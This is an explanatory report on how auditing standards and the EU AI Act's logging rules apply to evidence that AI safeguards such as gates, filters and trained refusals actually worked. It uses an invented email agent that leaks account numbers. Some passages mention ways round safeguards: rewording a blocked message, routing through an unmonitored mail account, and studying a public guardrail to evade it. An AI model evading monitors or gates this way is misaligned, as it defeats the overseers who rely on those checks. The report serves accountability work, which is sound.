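# Audit evidence and logging requirements for AI safeguards

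## What it takes to show that an AI safeguard worked

An AI safeguard, which auditors call a control, is anything an organisation puts in place to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system. Examples include training a model to decline certain requests, filtering its output, and requiring a person to approve each payment. Organisations make claims about their safeguards in contracts, product documents and reports to regulators, and people who rely on those claims may later ask for proof that a safeguard worked on a given day, for a given action. That proof depends largely on records. Auditing standards, laws and certification schemes therefore set requirements for evidence, and some require AI systems to keep a log, which is a stored, time-ordered record of events.

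The matter is pressing for AI agents, which are models that software connects to tools so that they can send messages, change files or make payments. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a company's agent that looks up customer records, then writes and sends an email for its operator. A day later, the recipient complains that the email disclosed information the company should have withheld. They judge that in most deployed agent systems, nobody can say with confidence what happened, whether the system complied with policy, or who or what was responsible.

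### One agent, three safeguards

In a similar, invented case, a firm's agent handles customer accounts and can send email outside the firm. Rule E-4 of the firm's policy forbids sending a customer's account number to any outside address except that customer's own. On 14 April the agent sends a spreadsheet to a supplier. On 14 May a customer whose account number was in the spreadsheet complains, and her lawyer asks the firm what its safeguard did on 14 April. What the lawyer can establish depends on which safeguard the firm had.

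Suppose the firm relied on training the model to refuse improper requests. The lawyer can ask for pre-release test results showing what share of such requests the model refused. But those tests used other requests on other days, and may have measured the wrong behaviour. *Mind the GAP*, a study cited in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), found that refusal in text is not an adequate proxy for safety in tool calls, and a tool call sent the spreadsheet. The best surviving evidence of what happened on 14 April would be a trace, which links the records of every step in a run, such as model calls, tool calls and approvals. A trace could show whether the model sent the message or declined to, but not whether the training was the reason. Running the model again on the same request would not establish much either, since outputs vary between runs and the firm may have updated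 the model since April.

Suppose the firm had put a filter between the agent and the mail server, and the filter blocked some messages but kept no records. The lawyer could learn that the firm bought the filter and switched it on, but little else. A firm can easily end up without these records. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running AI models, logging of model inputs and outputs is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Customers have to separately configure logging of what Bedrock's guardrails evaluated, as AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* explains.

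The last possibility is a gate, a safeguard that an action must pass before it takes effect. The gate checks each outgoing message against rule E-4, decides whether to allow it, block it or refer it to a person, and logs that decision, called a verdict. If the firm also keeps the old versions of its rules and its mail server's delivery log, the lawyer can follow an evidence chain, a set of records linking a rule and its version, a requested action, the verdict on it and what happened next.

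| Link in the chain | Record for the message of 14 April | Where the firm keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and version | E-4, version 2, in force since 1 March | Policy archive |
| Requested action | Send to the supplier's address, with one attachment (digital fingerprint noted) | Gate's log |
| Verdict | Allow, 10:32:07 | Gate's log |
| Outcome | Delivered 10:32:09, attachment with the same fingerprint | Mail server's log |

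The chain doesn't help the firm here, because it shows that the gate let the spreadsheet through, but it does answer the lawyer's question. It also comes close to meeting the test in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, which is whether a third party can later determine which policy was triggered, whether the guardrail ran, and which human or service owned the decision.

### Design and operation

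The question of whether a safeguard worked has two parts, which financial auditors call design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates US company auditors, defines both in *AS 2201*, its standard on internal controls. An auditor tests design effectiveness by asking whether a control would meet its objective if competent people with the necessary authority operated it as prescribed. To test operating effectiveness, the auditor asks whether the control is operating as designed and whether the person performing it has that authority and competence.

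A safeguard can pass the test of design and fail the test of operation, or the reverse. If an engineer had switched the gate off for three days in April, it would have failed in operation, though its design would be unchanged. The spreadsheet may well have got through because of a flaw in the design instead. If the builders made the gate read the body of each message but not the attachments, it ran as they intended on 14 April but could never have fully enforced E-4.

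Test results for refusal training and an inspection of the filter's settings are mostly evidence about design. It is harder to show how a safeguard operated over a past month. The PCAOB's standard accepts that some controls, such as management's philosophy and operating style, leave no documentary evidence of their operation. Auditors then use other procedures, such as observing the control or performing it again themselves. The standard ranks these procedures by the strength of the evidence they produce. Observing the filter in May, however, does not show how it operated in April.

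### Claim, criteria, evidence, conclusion

If the customer's lawyer does not want to take the firm's word, the firm can commission an assurance engagement. The firm makes a claim, and an independent practitioner, usually an accountant, gathers evidence, measures the claim against agreed criteria and writes a conclusion for the people who need to rely on it. The general international standard for this work, outside the audit and review of historical accounts, is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). National bodies republish it for their members, as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants did in 2022.

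Every engagement has at least three parties: the one responsible for the subject matter (here the firm), the practitioner, and the intended users of the report. The practitioner's conclusion gives either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner states that the claim holds in all material respects. Limited assurance requires less work, and the practitioner states only that they found nothing to suggest that the claim is materially wrong.

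The practitioner may not simply start. ISAE 3000 first requires a check that certain preconditions are present:

- the roles of the parties are suitable;
- the subject matter is appropriate, which means identifiable and capable of consistent measurement;
- the criteria are suitable, and available to the intended users;
- the practitioner expects to be able to obtain the evidence that the conclusion needs;
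- the conclusion will go into a written report;
- the engagement has a rational purpose.

If a precondition is missing and the parties cannot fix that, the practitioner must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it.

For AI safeguards, the preconditions that are hard to meet are suitable criteria and evidence. Criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, where "reliable" means that different practitioners would reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. The standard rules out vague descriptions of expectations, so a claim such as "our agent handles customer data responsibly" does not qualify. The standard's example is much narrower: "ABC's internal control operated effectively in terms of XYZ criteria during the period". It names a control, the criteria and a period. So does a claim that the gate checked every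 outbound message in April against version 2 of E-4 and blocked each one that broke it. Where suitable criteria exist for only part of a subject, the practitioner can report on that part, so a firm that cannot get assurance on "safe" may still get it on E-4.

The IAASB lists reasons why expected evidence may be unavailable: the practitioner arrived too late, the organisation disposed of it under its retention policy, the responsible party restricted access, or the information systems were inadequate. The filter without a log falls under the last of these. A practitioner who learns at the outset that there is no log has grounds to refuse a claim about the filter's operation in April, however good the filter is. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adapts the IAASB's preconditions to agents and also requires the claim to name who writes each record.

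That demand is for independence, which an agent's own reports lack. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes a procurement agent that matches orders, invoices and goods receipts and issues a monthly attestation about its own exceptions. One type of failure in the example is undetectable because nothing links the agent's account to a record of what happened. An internal audit does not raise the grade if the audit team uses a second agent from the same model family, with the same connectors and the provider's logs. The example is a constructed case and not an experiment, but its reasoning applies directly to the email agent. If an auditor asks that agent in May whether it followed E-4 in April, the answer is not independent evidence, because it comes from the system under examination.

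### Configured, ran, decided correctly

Records about a safeguard can support three findings, each of which needs its own evidence: that the firm had configured it, that it ran on the action in question, and that it decided correctly.

Settings files, policies and purchase orders are evidence of configuration. According to Zhao, a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only a record of the run shows what it did. Not every record of the run is enough, however. An article from ISACA, a professional association for information-systems auditors, describes an internal assistant that answers a question about executive pay using data the requester had no right to see. The organisation has logged the question, the answer and the time. This transcript does not show whether a policy check ran, whether a safeguard filtered or allowed the response, or whether anything bypassed the controls.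 Reading the answer more closely does not help, because it may be accurate even though the requester should not have received it.

Even very strong proof that a safeguard ran can leave doubt about whether its decisions were correct. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets users check whether a remote agent applies the guardrail its developer advertises. The developer runs the agent inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest. When the guardrail program loads, the environment computes a fingerprint of its code. For each response, it signs a document containing this fingerprint and another of the user's input and the response. The user computes the expected fingerprints, using the guardrail's public source code, and compares them with those in the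 document. In tests, the researchers altered a line of the guardrail (10 trials), a byte of the signed document (100 trials) or the response (100 trials), and verification detected every change.

In one set-up, Jin and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as the guardrail, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Its recall on unsafe content was 0.54 and its precision 0.59, so it missed 46 of every 100 unsafe items, and about four in ten of the items it flagged were safe. A user could therefore hold a valid proof that the guardrail had examined a response, even if the guardrail had wrongly passed an unsafe one. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their proof as proof of safety, and add that a malicious developer could study the public guardrail and devise ways around it.

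Some rules make decisions easier to check afterwards than others. Nian and colleagues use the term structural policy for a rule that a machine can check from recorded fields, such as one requiring the user's approval before a certain tool is used. E-4 comes close to this. An auditor can take the spreadsheet from the mail archive, confirm by its fingerprint that it is the file the gate let through, search it for account numbers and find that the verdict was wrong. An auditor can't check a rule against "anything confidential" in this way. In *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026), a gate compares an agent's tool calls with a list of expected ones, but a language model judges whether an action complies with privacy law. The system keeps a tamper-resistant record of every action and verdict, so an outsider can confirm what the model decided, but measuring how often it is right requires cases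 where people have already settled the answer.

### What a missing record leaves open

The filter's log has no entries for 14 April. The filter may have crashed that morning, or it may have examined the spreadsheet and passed it by mistake. The agent may have used a mail account that the filter did not cover. The filter may also have blocked a first version and then let a reworded one through. Any of these would leave the same empty log, so the log cannot show whether the filter ran.

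Nian and colleagues treat this as a third outcome, undecidable from the record, alongside "comply" and "violate". They show that a rule is undecidable if it depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, however many other events the system has logged. For example, a gate that logged thousands of verdicts without the recipients' addresses would leave E-4 undecidable for every message that carried an account number. Gaps between recorded steps cause a similar problem, since an auditor often cannot tell whether a step did not happen or happened without being recorded. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may help, though the researchers regard the problem as open.

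Auditors distinguish claims they could not verify from claims they found to be false. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner who cannot obtain sufficient evidence qualifies the conclusion, declines to give one, or withdraws. The practitioner gives an adverse conclusion only when the evidence shows that a claim is materially wrong.

The gap still hurts the firm more than the customer. Her lawyer needs only the mail server's copy of the spreadsheet to show that the protection failed for that message. To show that the filter worked throughout April, the firm would need evidence about all the other messages, and it has none. Under the PCAOB's standard, concluding that a control is not operating effectively generally takes less evidence than concluding that it is. But one failure does not necessarily make a control ineffective, because the same standard allows for some deviation in an effective control.

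The absence of an event from a log is evidence that it did not happen only if the log contains every event that it should. Zhao therefore counts a missing approval as a violation only where the record that should hold it is complete for the period. Completeness is different from integrity, which means that nobody has changed a record since it was written. Technical protections such as hash chains make later edits detectable, but they don't detect an entry that nobody wrote, so a log that lacks one email in a hundred can pass every check for tampering. To test whether the gate's log for April is complete, an auditor would have to use the mail server to list the messages that left the firm, then look in the log for a verdict on each.

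## How financial auditors test automated controls

Financial auditors were testing controls inside software long before companies deployed AI agents. In the United States, they follow AS 2201, a 2007 standard for auditing a company's internal control over financial reporting, the processes meant to keep its financial statements reliable. The auditor looks for material weaknesses, which are deficiencies that create a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent a material misstatement or detect it in time. A company with even one material weakness cannot consider its internal control effective.

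Suppose a company's accounting software pays an invoice only if it matches a purchase order and a record that the goods arrived. The software holds any other invoice until a manager releases it. The auditor has to decide how much evidence to gather before concluding whether this control works.

### From asking to reperforming

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by the evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most:

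1. Inquiry. The auditor asks the accounts manager what the software does with an invoice that doesn't match.
2. Observation. The auditor watches a clerk enter a mismatched invoice and sees the software hold it.
3. Inspection of documents. The auditor reads the list of held invoices and the managers' approvals for those they released.
4. Reperformance. The auditor takes invoices that the software has already processed, matches them to orders and receipts independently, and compares the results with the software's.

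The PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, defines inquiry as seeking information from knowledgeable persons. Inquiry alone does not provide sufficient evidence to conclude that a control is effective, because people tend to describe how a system is supposed to work and may not know that it has stopped working. An AI agent's answer to a question about its own conduct would be no stronger evidence than a person's answer to an auditor's inquiry.

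Under AS 1105, observation provides evidence only about the time when the auditor is watching, and people may do a job differently when they know they are being watched. Inspection can cover earlier events, because an auditor in January can read an approval that a manager gave the previous March. But the approval does not show that the manager checked anything before giving it. Reperformance avoids this problem because the auditor works out the right answer independently.

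Auditors usually combine these tests. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the company's financial records, questioning staff at each important step and using the same documents and systems they do. A walkthrough is usually enough to evaluate a control's design. Depending on the risk, it may also be enough to show that the control operated. This risk combines the chance that the control is ineffective with the chance that a material weakness would result if it were. The higher the risk, the more evidence the auditor needs.

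### No records, and no errors

The PCAOB expects that small companies will more often have undocumented controls, and it allows their auditors to combine inquiry with observation, inspection of less formal documents, and reperformance of certain controls. For example, if an owner reviews the week's payments every Friday but signs nothing, the auditor can interview her, observe one review, read the emails in which she questioned particular payments, and repeat some of her reviews.

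The same approach would provide some evidence for the email filter without a log. If staff complained to the help desk on 9 and 22 April that the filter had blocked their messages, those complaints would be evidence that it was running on those two days, but not that it was running on the 14th. Whether this evidence is enough depends on how much harm a failure could do, and an auditor would probably want more for a filter that protects customers' account numbers.

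Under AS 2201, a company without records cannot prove that a control worked by pointing out that nothing went wrong. Auditors must test a selected control directly, even if their tests of the figures in the accounts, such as comparing recorded payments with bank statements, find no misstatements. The standard states that a control's effectiveness "cannot be inferred from the absence of misstatements". The accounts could be right because no bad invoice arrived that year, or because a different control caught the ones that did. Auditors do consider a clean result when deciding how much direct testing the control needs.

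The rule matters even more for AI safeguards, where a company may have little evidence beyond a month without incidents. If no account number leaked in April, the gate may have stopped every attempt, or the agent may never have tried to send one. The absence of leaks is evidence about the gate only in the first case. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor has to examine records of messages the gate blocked or test the gate with forbidden messages.

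### Why software needs less testing than people

A clerk who matches invoices by hand may be careful on some days and tired on others, so the auditor checks work from many days. Software that applies a fixed rule treats the same invoice the same way every day, unless someone changes the software or it stops running. AS 2201 therefore treats an automated control as generally lower in risk, but only if the relevant general IT controls are effective. These controls cover program changes, access to programs and computer operations. For invoice-matching software, they determine who can edit the matching code, who tests and approves an edit, who holds the administrator's password, and who finds out if the overnight run fails.

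In later years the auditor may go further and use a method called benchmarking, which works as follows:

1. In the first year, the auditor tests the automated control itself. The result is the baseline.
2. In the next year, the auditor tests the general IT controls again.
3. The auditor verifies that the automated control has not changed since the baseline, for instance from a report of the dates on which the company compiled the programs now in use.
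4. If both checks succeed, the auditor may conclude that the control is still effective without repeating the first year's tests of it.

The PCAOB considers benchmarking better suited to controls that an auditor can match to a defined program in an application that seldom changes. Benchmarking can be especially effective for purchased software whose vendor doesn't let customers change the source code.

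The standard describes two ways an unchanged program can still go wrong. Someone may alter data it depends on, such as the table of rates used to calculate interest income. The business may also change. In the PCAOB's example, a control designed on the assumption that a file would contain only positive amounts stops being effective once staff begin posting credits as negative amounts. Auditors therefore have to establish a new baseline from time to time.

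The international standards rest on similar reasoning. Under the IAASB's *ISA 330*, an auditor testing controls must combine inquiry with other procedures to find out how the company applied them at relevant times during the period, how consistently, and "by whom or by what means". The AUASB's *ASA 315 Appendix 5* (2021), the Australian version of an international text on assessing risk, gives a reason to expect consistency from a computer. It says one general benefit of IT is that a company can "consistently apply predefined business rules" to large volumes of transactions. The word "predefined" matters for AI safeguards because some of them contain no such rule.

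In August the IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to ISA 330 and to two related standards, on audit evidence and analytical procedures. Comments close on 15 December 2026, and the IAASB aims to finish the revisions in the last quarter of 2027.

### A fixed rule, a classifier and a trained refusal

The first column of the table below lists conditions from the passages of AS 2201 on automated controls. Those passages do not mention classifiers or language models, so the other columns are this report's analysis of how well three kinds of AI safeguard meet the conditions.

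| Condition for lighter testing | Fixed permission rule | Statistical classifier | Trained refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor can match the control to a defined program | Yes, a few lines of code | Partly: a model file and a threshold | No, the behaviour is spread through the whole model |
| The auditor can verify that it has not changed | Yes, from code and change records | Yes, if the firm holds the file | Only if the provider fixes the version and the firm keeps its instructions to the model |
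| The data it depends on are intact | Lists of tools, people and addresses | Threshold and any word lists | Instructions and everything else in the model's input |
| The business around it has not changed | Matters if new kinds of action appear | Matters whenever the content changes | Matters whenever the requests change |
| It requires little judgment | Yes | No | No |

The reasoning auditors use for financial software applies almost unchanged to a rule that an AI agent may never call the payments tool. The code for this rule has two branches, one for the payments tool and one for everything else. An auditor can test each branch once, confirm that the agent has no other way to make a payment, and then rely on change records.

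Rule E-4 is less simple because it lets the agent send an account number to the customer's own address. The gate needs a table of those addresses, just as the interest program needs its table of rates. If someone enters a supplier's address in a customer's file, the gate will let that customer's account number go to the supplier, even though its code works correctly. The gate that reads message bodies but not attachments is like the control that assumed positive amounts. It may have worked well while the agent sent only plain text.

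Only half of this argument applies to a classifier. If the firm stores the model file itself and sets the software so that the same input always produces the same score, the auditor can verify that the file and the threshold have not changed, as with any program. This ensures that a message the classifier judged correctly in March will get the same verdict in May, but not that the classifier will judge a different message correctly. One test of a branch in a fixed rule covers every input that takes that branch, but no single test of a classifier covers a group of inputs in this way.

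An error rate therefore carries over from one year to the next. If nobody changed the guardrail model that Jin and colleagues tested, it would go on missing nearly half of the unsafe items in similar traffic, and an auditor who relied on benchmarking would confirm only that it was as unreliable as before. Under AS 2201, the complexity of a control and the judgments involved in operating it also affect its risk. Automation is a reason to test a classifier less, but an auditor would have good reason to give more weight to the judgments it makes, which are a reason to test it more.

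Trained refusal is the worst fit for this kind of testing. No separate program performs the refusal, so the auditor can't match the control to a program, and changes made for other purposes, including edits to the firm's own instructions to the model, can affect it. The PCAOB's point about purchased software also applies differently here. A customer who can't alter an accounting package's source code knows that it will stay the same until the next version, but a model rented over the internet can be changed by its provider even though the customer can't alter it. Evidence about those changes has to come from the provider, perhaps in a service auditor's report such as a SOC 2 report. The customer's general IT controls can establish which version the agent called and with what instructions, but how often that version refuses has to be measured.

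### What a test in May can show about April

Reperformance ranks highest among the four tests, but the term can refer to several different procedures. An auditor who arrives in May and wants to know how the gate performed in April could send it new test messages, some of which break E-4. The auditor could instead run April's messages from the mail archive through the gate as it stands in May, or independently apply E-4 to those messages and compare the results with the verdicts in April's log.

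Only the comparison with April's verdicts tests April's decisions directly, and it requires both the archive and the log. Running old or new messages through the gate in May shows what the gate does in May. To apply that result to April, the auditor needs evidence from the general IT controls that the code, the rule and the address table were the same then. If reliable change records show no edits since 1 March, a fixed rule would have given the same verdict in April, provided that it ran.

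That condition needs separate evidence, because a test in May will not show whether the gate was off for part of April. The auditor would have to check records of who switched the gate on and off, monitoring alerts, or the logged verdicts.

A language model's output can vary even when the version and instructions are identical, so rerunning a request can't establish what the model did the first time. If an auditor repeats a request from 14 April 100 times and the model refuses 95 times, the result is useful evidence of how often the model tends to refuse that request, but it doesn't establish whether the model refused on 14 April.

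An audit opinion under AS 2201 would not establish what happened in April either. The opinion covers the company's controls as of the end of its financial year. The auditor needs evidence that they worked for a sufficient period before then, which may be less than the full year. If the company replaces a faulty control and the new one has run for long enough to test, the auditor does not have to test the old one for that opinion. A company could therefore have a faulty gate in April, replace it in June, and properly receive a clean opinion as of 31 December.

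The audit of the financial statements is stricter in this respect. An auditor who wants to rely on a control to reduce their checking of the accounts must have evidence that the control operated effectively throughout the period of reliance. The lawyer who asks about 14 April and a regulator who asks about a quarter both need this kind of evidence.

Auditors often test controls before the end of the year and then have to cover the remaining months. If the risk is low that a control has stopped working since the earlier test, AS 2201 relaxes its rule against relying on inquiry alone, and asking the staff may be enough to update the result. Relying on staff answers alone would be hard to justify for an agent whose model, instructions and tools change every few weeks.

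### How many verdicts to check

If one test per branch is not enough, the auditor needs a sample. AS 2201 sets no sample size and states only that more extensive testing yields more evidence. The auditor can calculate the size using ordinary statistics.

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the gate's verdicts in April were wrong, and that the auditor picks *n* verdicts at random. Each one has a probability of 1 − *p* of being right, so the probability that all of them are right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor wants that probability to be low, because it is the chance that a gate this bad would pass the test. Setting the limit at 0.10 gives

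(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.10, and so *n* ≥ ln(0.10) / ln(1 − *p*).

For small failure rates this is roughly 2.3 divided by *p*. The table gives the exact numbers, with a stricter limit of 0.05 for comparison. They all apply only if the auditor finds no wrong verdicts.

| Failure rate to rule out | Verdicts to check at 90% confidence | Verdicts to check at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
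| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

An auditor who finds one wrong verdict in a sample of 45 can no longer rule out a failure rate of 5%, only rates above about 8.4%. Ruling out 5% despite one wrong verdict requires a sample of 77 verdicts.

Stronger claims take much more time to test. If a person needs five minutes to judge each message, 45 messages take less than four hours and 2,302 take about 190 hours. Even at a failure rate of 0.1%, an agent that sends 100,000 messages a month would make about 100 mistakes a month.

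To check whether a verdict was correct, an auditor has to judge the case again from the message and its attachment, because the log entry shows only that the gate reached a verdict. The auditor can't do this if the firm keeps its verdicts but deletes the messages.

Random sampling can also fail to reveal a high miss rate when violations are rare. Suppose the agent tried to send 10,000 messages in April, of which 50 broke E-4, and the gate blocked 25 of those and allowed the other 25. The gate missed half of the violations, but only 25 of its 9,975 "allow" verdicts (0.25%) were wrong. A random sample of 230 "allow" verdicts would include none of the wrong ones about 56% of the time. In that case, the auditor could truthfully report, with 90% confidence, that fewer than 1% of the "allow" verdicts were wrong, and readers could easily conclude that the gate catches nearly all violations.

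AS 1105 offers two alternatives to sampling. The auditor can select specific items, such as every message that sent an attachment to an address the agent had not used before. This would probably find more failures per hour of work, but the auditor can't project the results onto the rest of the messages. The auditor can also test every item, and the standard gives the example of a procedure that can be automated effectively and applied to the whole population. E-4 can be tested this way because a program can search all 10,000 messages and their attachments for account numbers and compare each recipient with the customer file. With a vaguer rule, people would still have to read the messages. The auditor should use a separate program, since the gate's own code would skip the attachments again.

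### Whether the population is complete

This arithmetic assumes that every case had a chance of being selected. If 10,000 messages left the firm in April and the gate's log contains verdicts on only 9,800 of them, a sample from the log can support a conclusion about only those 9,800. The other 200 are the messages most likely to have bypassed the gate. If 1% of the logged verdicts were wrong and all 200 unlogged messages broke the rule, the failure rate for the month would be close to 3%, but an auditor sampling from the log would estimate about 1%.

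Auditors can avoid this by drawing the sample from the mail server's list instead and counting any message without a verdict as a failure. This works as long as the list is complete, which is hard to prove.

Financial auditors often do too little to test whether the data and reports they use, including those from the company itself, are accurate and complete. The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) notes this deficiency in about 17% of comment forms in each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles. Inspectors use these forms to first notify an audit firm of a deficiency. The report gives the example of an auditor who checks equipment purchases against a list from the company. If nobody has tested whether the list is complete, the auditor may be unable to detect errors or fictitious entries.

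The staff found the same problem in controls that depend on reports. When a manager reviews a system-generated report, the review is only as reliable as the report, so the auditor has to test the controls over both. Many AI safeguards work this way. If a gate refers doubtful messages to a supervisor in a weekly list, and a fault leaves some of them off, the supervisor can review every listed item carefully and still miss an important message.

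### Using the company's own electronic records

Under AS 1105, an auditor who relies on information the company produced must first test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. The auditor must also evaluate whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the purpose. A gate's log without recipients' addresses would not be detailed enough, even if it were accurate.

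The PCAOB amended the standard in June 2024 to deal with electronic information more specifically. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, approved the changes that August (*Order Granting Approval of Amendments*, 2024). They apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so 2026 is the first year covered for companies that report by calendar year. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), the amendments concern auditors' use of software to analyse data, sometimes whole populations of transactions, and do not specifically address artificial intelligence.

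One of the new paragraphs, which matters for AI logs, covers electronic information that companies receive from others and often pass on to auditors, such as customers' purchase orders or shipping documents. Evidence from outside the company is generally more reliable, but the company could have altered this information before passing it on. The earlier standard did not specify how the auditor should address that risk. The auditor must now understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, then either test whether the company modified it or test the controls over its handling.

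An auditor would need to take the same care with an outside mail provider's delivery log, or a model provider's record of calls, if the firm downloads it and passes it on as a spreadsheet. Either record would be better evidence if the auditor got it directly from the provider, since AS 1105 ranks evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly.

The amended text also gives more weight to general IT controls. Information that a company produces, or passes on in electronic form, is more reliable when these controls are effective. The gate and its log therefore both depend on these controls. If an engineer can change the gate's code without approval and can also edit the database that holds its verdicts, the auditor cannot assume that the gate worked the same way in April as it does in May, and cannot rely on the log to check.

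## The European Union's logging rules for high-risk AI

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems that the law classes as high-risk to be able to generate logs automatically. Auditing standards, by contrast, let a company run a control without keeping records, though its auditor may then be unable to rely on that control.

High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and some kinds of biometric identification. The second is systems that are products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of those products, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale, as many medical devices do. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it in its work.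 A firm that builds an agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

### What the system must be able to record

A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. A register that staff fill in by hand would not be enough. The log must be able to capture events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in its original compliance assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose;
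- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market;
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation.

The EU AI Act also requires the level of traceability to suit the system's intended purpose. For most systems it specifies no log fields, not even the time of an event or the system's output. The provider must work out from the purposes which records to keep, and a system could satisfy Article 12 yet lack the records needed to settle a particular claim.

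Remote biometric identification is the exception. These systems identify people at a distance by comparing them with a database, as when a police camera checks passing faces against a watchlist. Their logs must contain at least:

- the date and time at which each use started and ended;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data for which the search led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

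An auditor can use these fields to identify false matches, but not missed ones. Suppose that 10,000 people walk past a camera and the system reports 40 matches. The auditor can review the 40 images and find that, say, 10 of the matches were wrong. But the log need not contain the other 9,960 faces, so the auditor cannot find out how many people on the watchlist the system missed. Checking for them would require storing images of thousands of people who are not on the watchlist.

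### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs their systems generate if those logs are under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law requires.

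Different companies will often control different parts of the logs. If the email agent from the earlier example runs on its provider's servers, the provider may hold the trace of what the agent did, while the firm holds the mail server's delivery log. Neither article requires one party to assemble the full evidence chain, so the customer's lawyer might have to request records from both companies, and either could have deleted its part.

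Six months is also short for a dispute. If the customer had found out about the spreadsheet in November instead of May, the firm might already have lawfully deleted the log, provided six months was an appropriate period for this system. Article 18, by contrast, requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after it goes on the market. Evidence of a safeguard's design may therefore outlast evidence of its operation by more than nine years.

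### When the rules apply, and the fines

None of these duties applies yet. They were to start for Annex III systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the dates are now:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III;
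- 2 August 2028 for AI in the products that Annex I covers.

The Omnibus did not amend Articles 12, 19 or 26, but it changed how they apply to some products. Machinery moves to a separate regime, and the European Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law by 2 August 2028. For other Annex I products, the Commission may limit specific duties, including logging, where product law already gives equivalent protection.

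The Act gives older systems a wide exemption. If a provider lawfully put a system on the market or into service before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. One unit supplied in time covers later units of the same type and model. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A provider could therefore sell a high-risk system without logs in November 2027 and keep selling it. This will help makers of stable products more than makers of AI agents, who often replace the underlying model. The text does not settle whether a new model is a significant change of design, but a provider would have some trouble arguing that it isn't.

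Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for providers whose systems cannot log and for providers or deployers that fail to keep their logs. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and the European Union has extended this rule to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would therefore face a fine of at most €3 million. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, such as an edited log, carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

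National authorities will do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises providers that built both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it, with some exceptions, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement, or after the end of a continuing one, but the minimum retention period for logs is six months. The AI Office can order a company to retain data and documents, but this won't recover anything the company has already deleted.

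### The two draft standards

Article 12 is general, and two draft standards are meant to supply the detail. Providers do not have to follow them, but once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to that standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, are preparing the European draft, prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, appears in a European edition as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard gives the technical specification, and the European one places it within the regulation and maps its clauses to the Act. The European draft lists the international one among the documents a provider needs to apply it.

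| | prEN 18229-1 | ISO/IEC 24970 |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Turn Article 12 into requirements for providers | Describe how to design and run a logging system |
| Contents | Events for each legal purpose, levels of traceability, retention, biometric identification, documentation | Log entries, triggers, information to record, timestamps, storage, access |
| Latest reported stage | Public enquiry, opened 28 May 2026 | Final draft, reached by June 2026 |
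| Planned European publication | 30 May 2027 | 14 June 2027 |

Neither text was final when Smith wrote in June. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards institute, now lists the German edition of ISO/IEC 24970 as a project based on the final European draft. If CEN keeps to its planned date, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months after prEN 18229-1 is published before their duties start. The presumption of conformity will apply only once the standard is cited in the Official Journal.

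Neither draft gives providers a fixed list of events that suits every system. Together, they take a provider through roughly these steps:

1. List the situations that could cause harm. For the email agent, one is a message with a customer's account number that is about to go to somebody else.
2. Decide which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which of the relevant ones to log. The international draft requires the provider to consider risk in each of these decisions. Candidates here include each verdict, each edit to the address table and each failure of the gate to respond.
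3. Set the level of traceability. The European draft has a table for this, which begins by asking whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must ensure that the logs last until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it.
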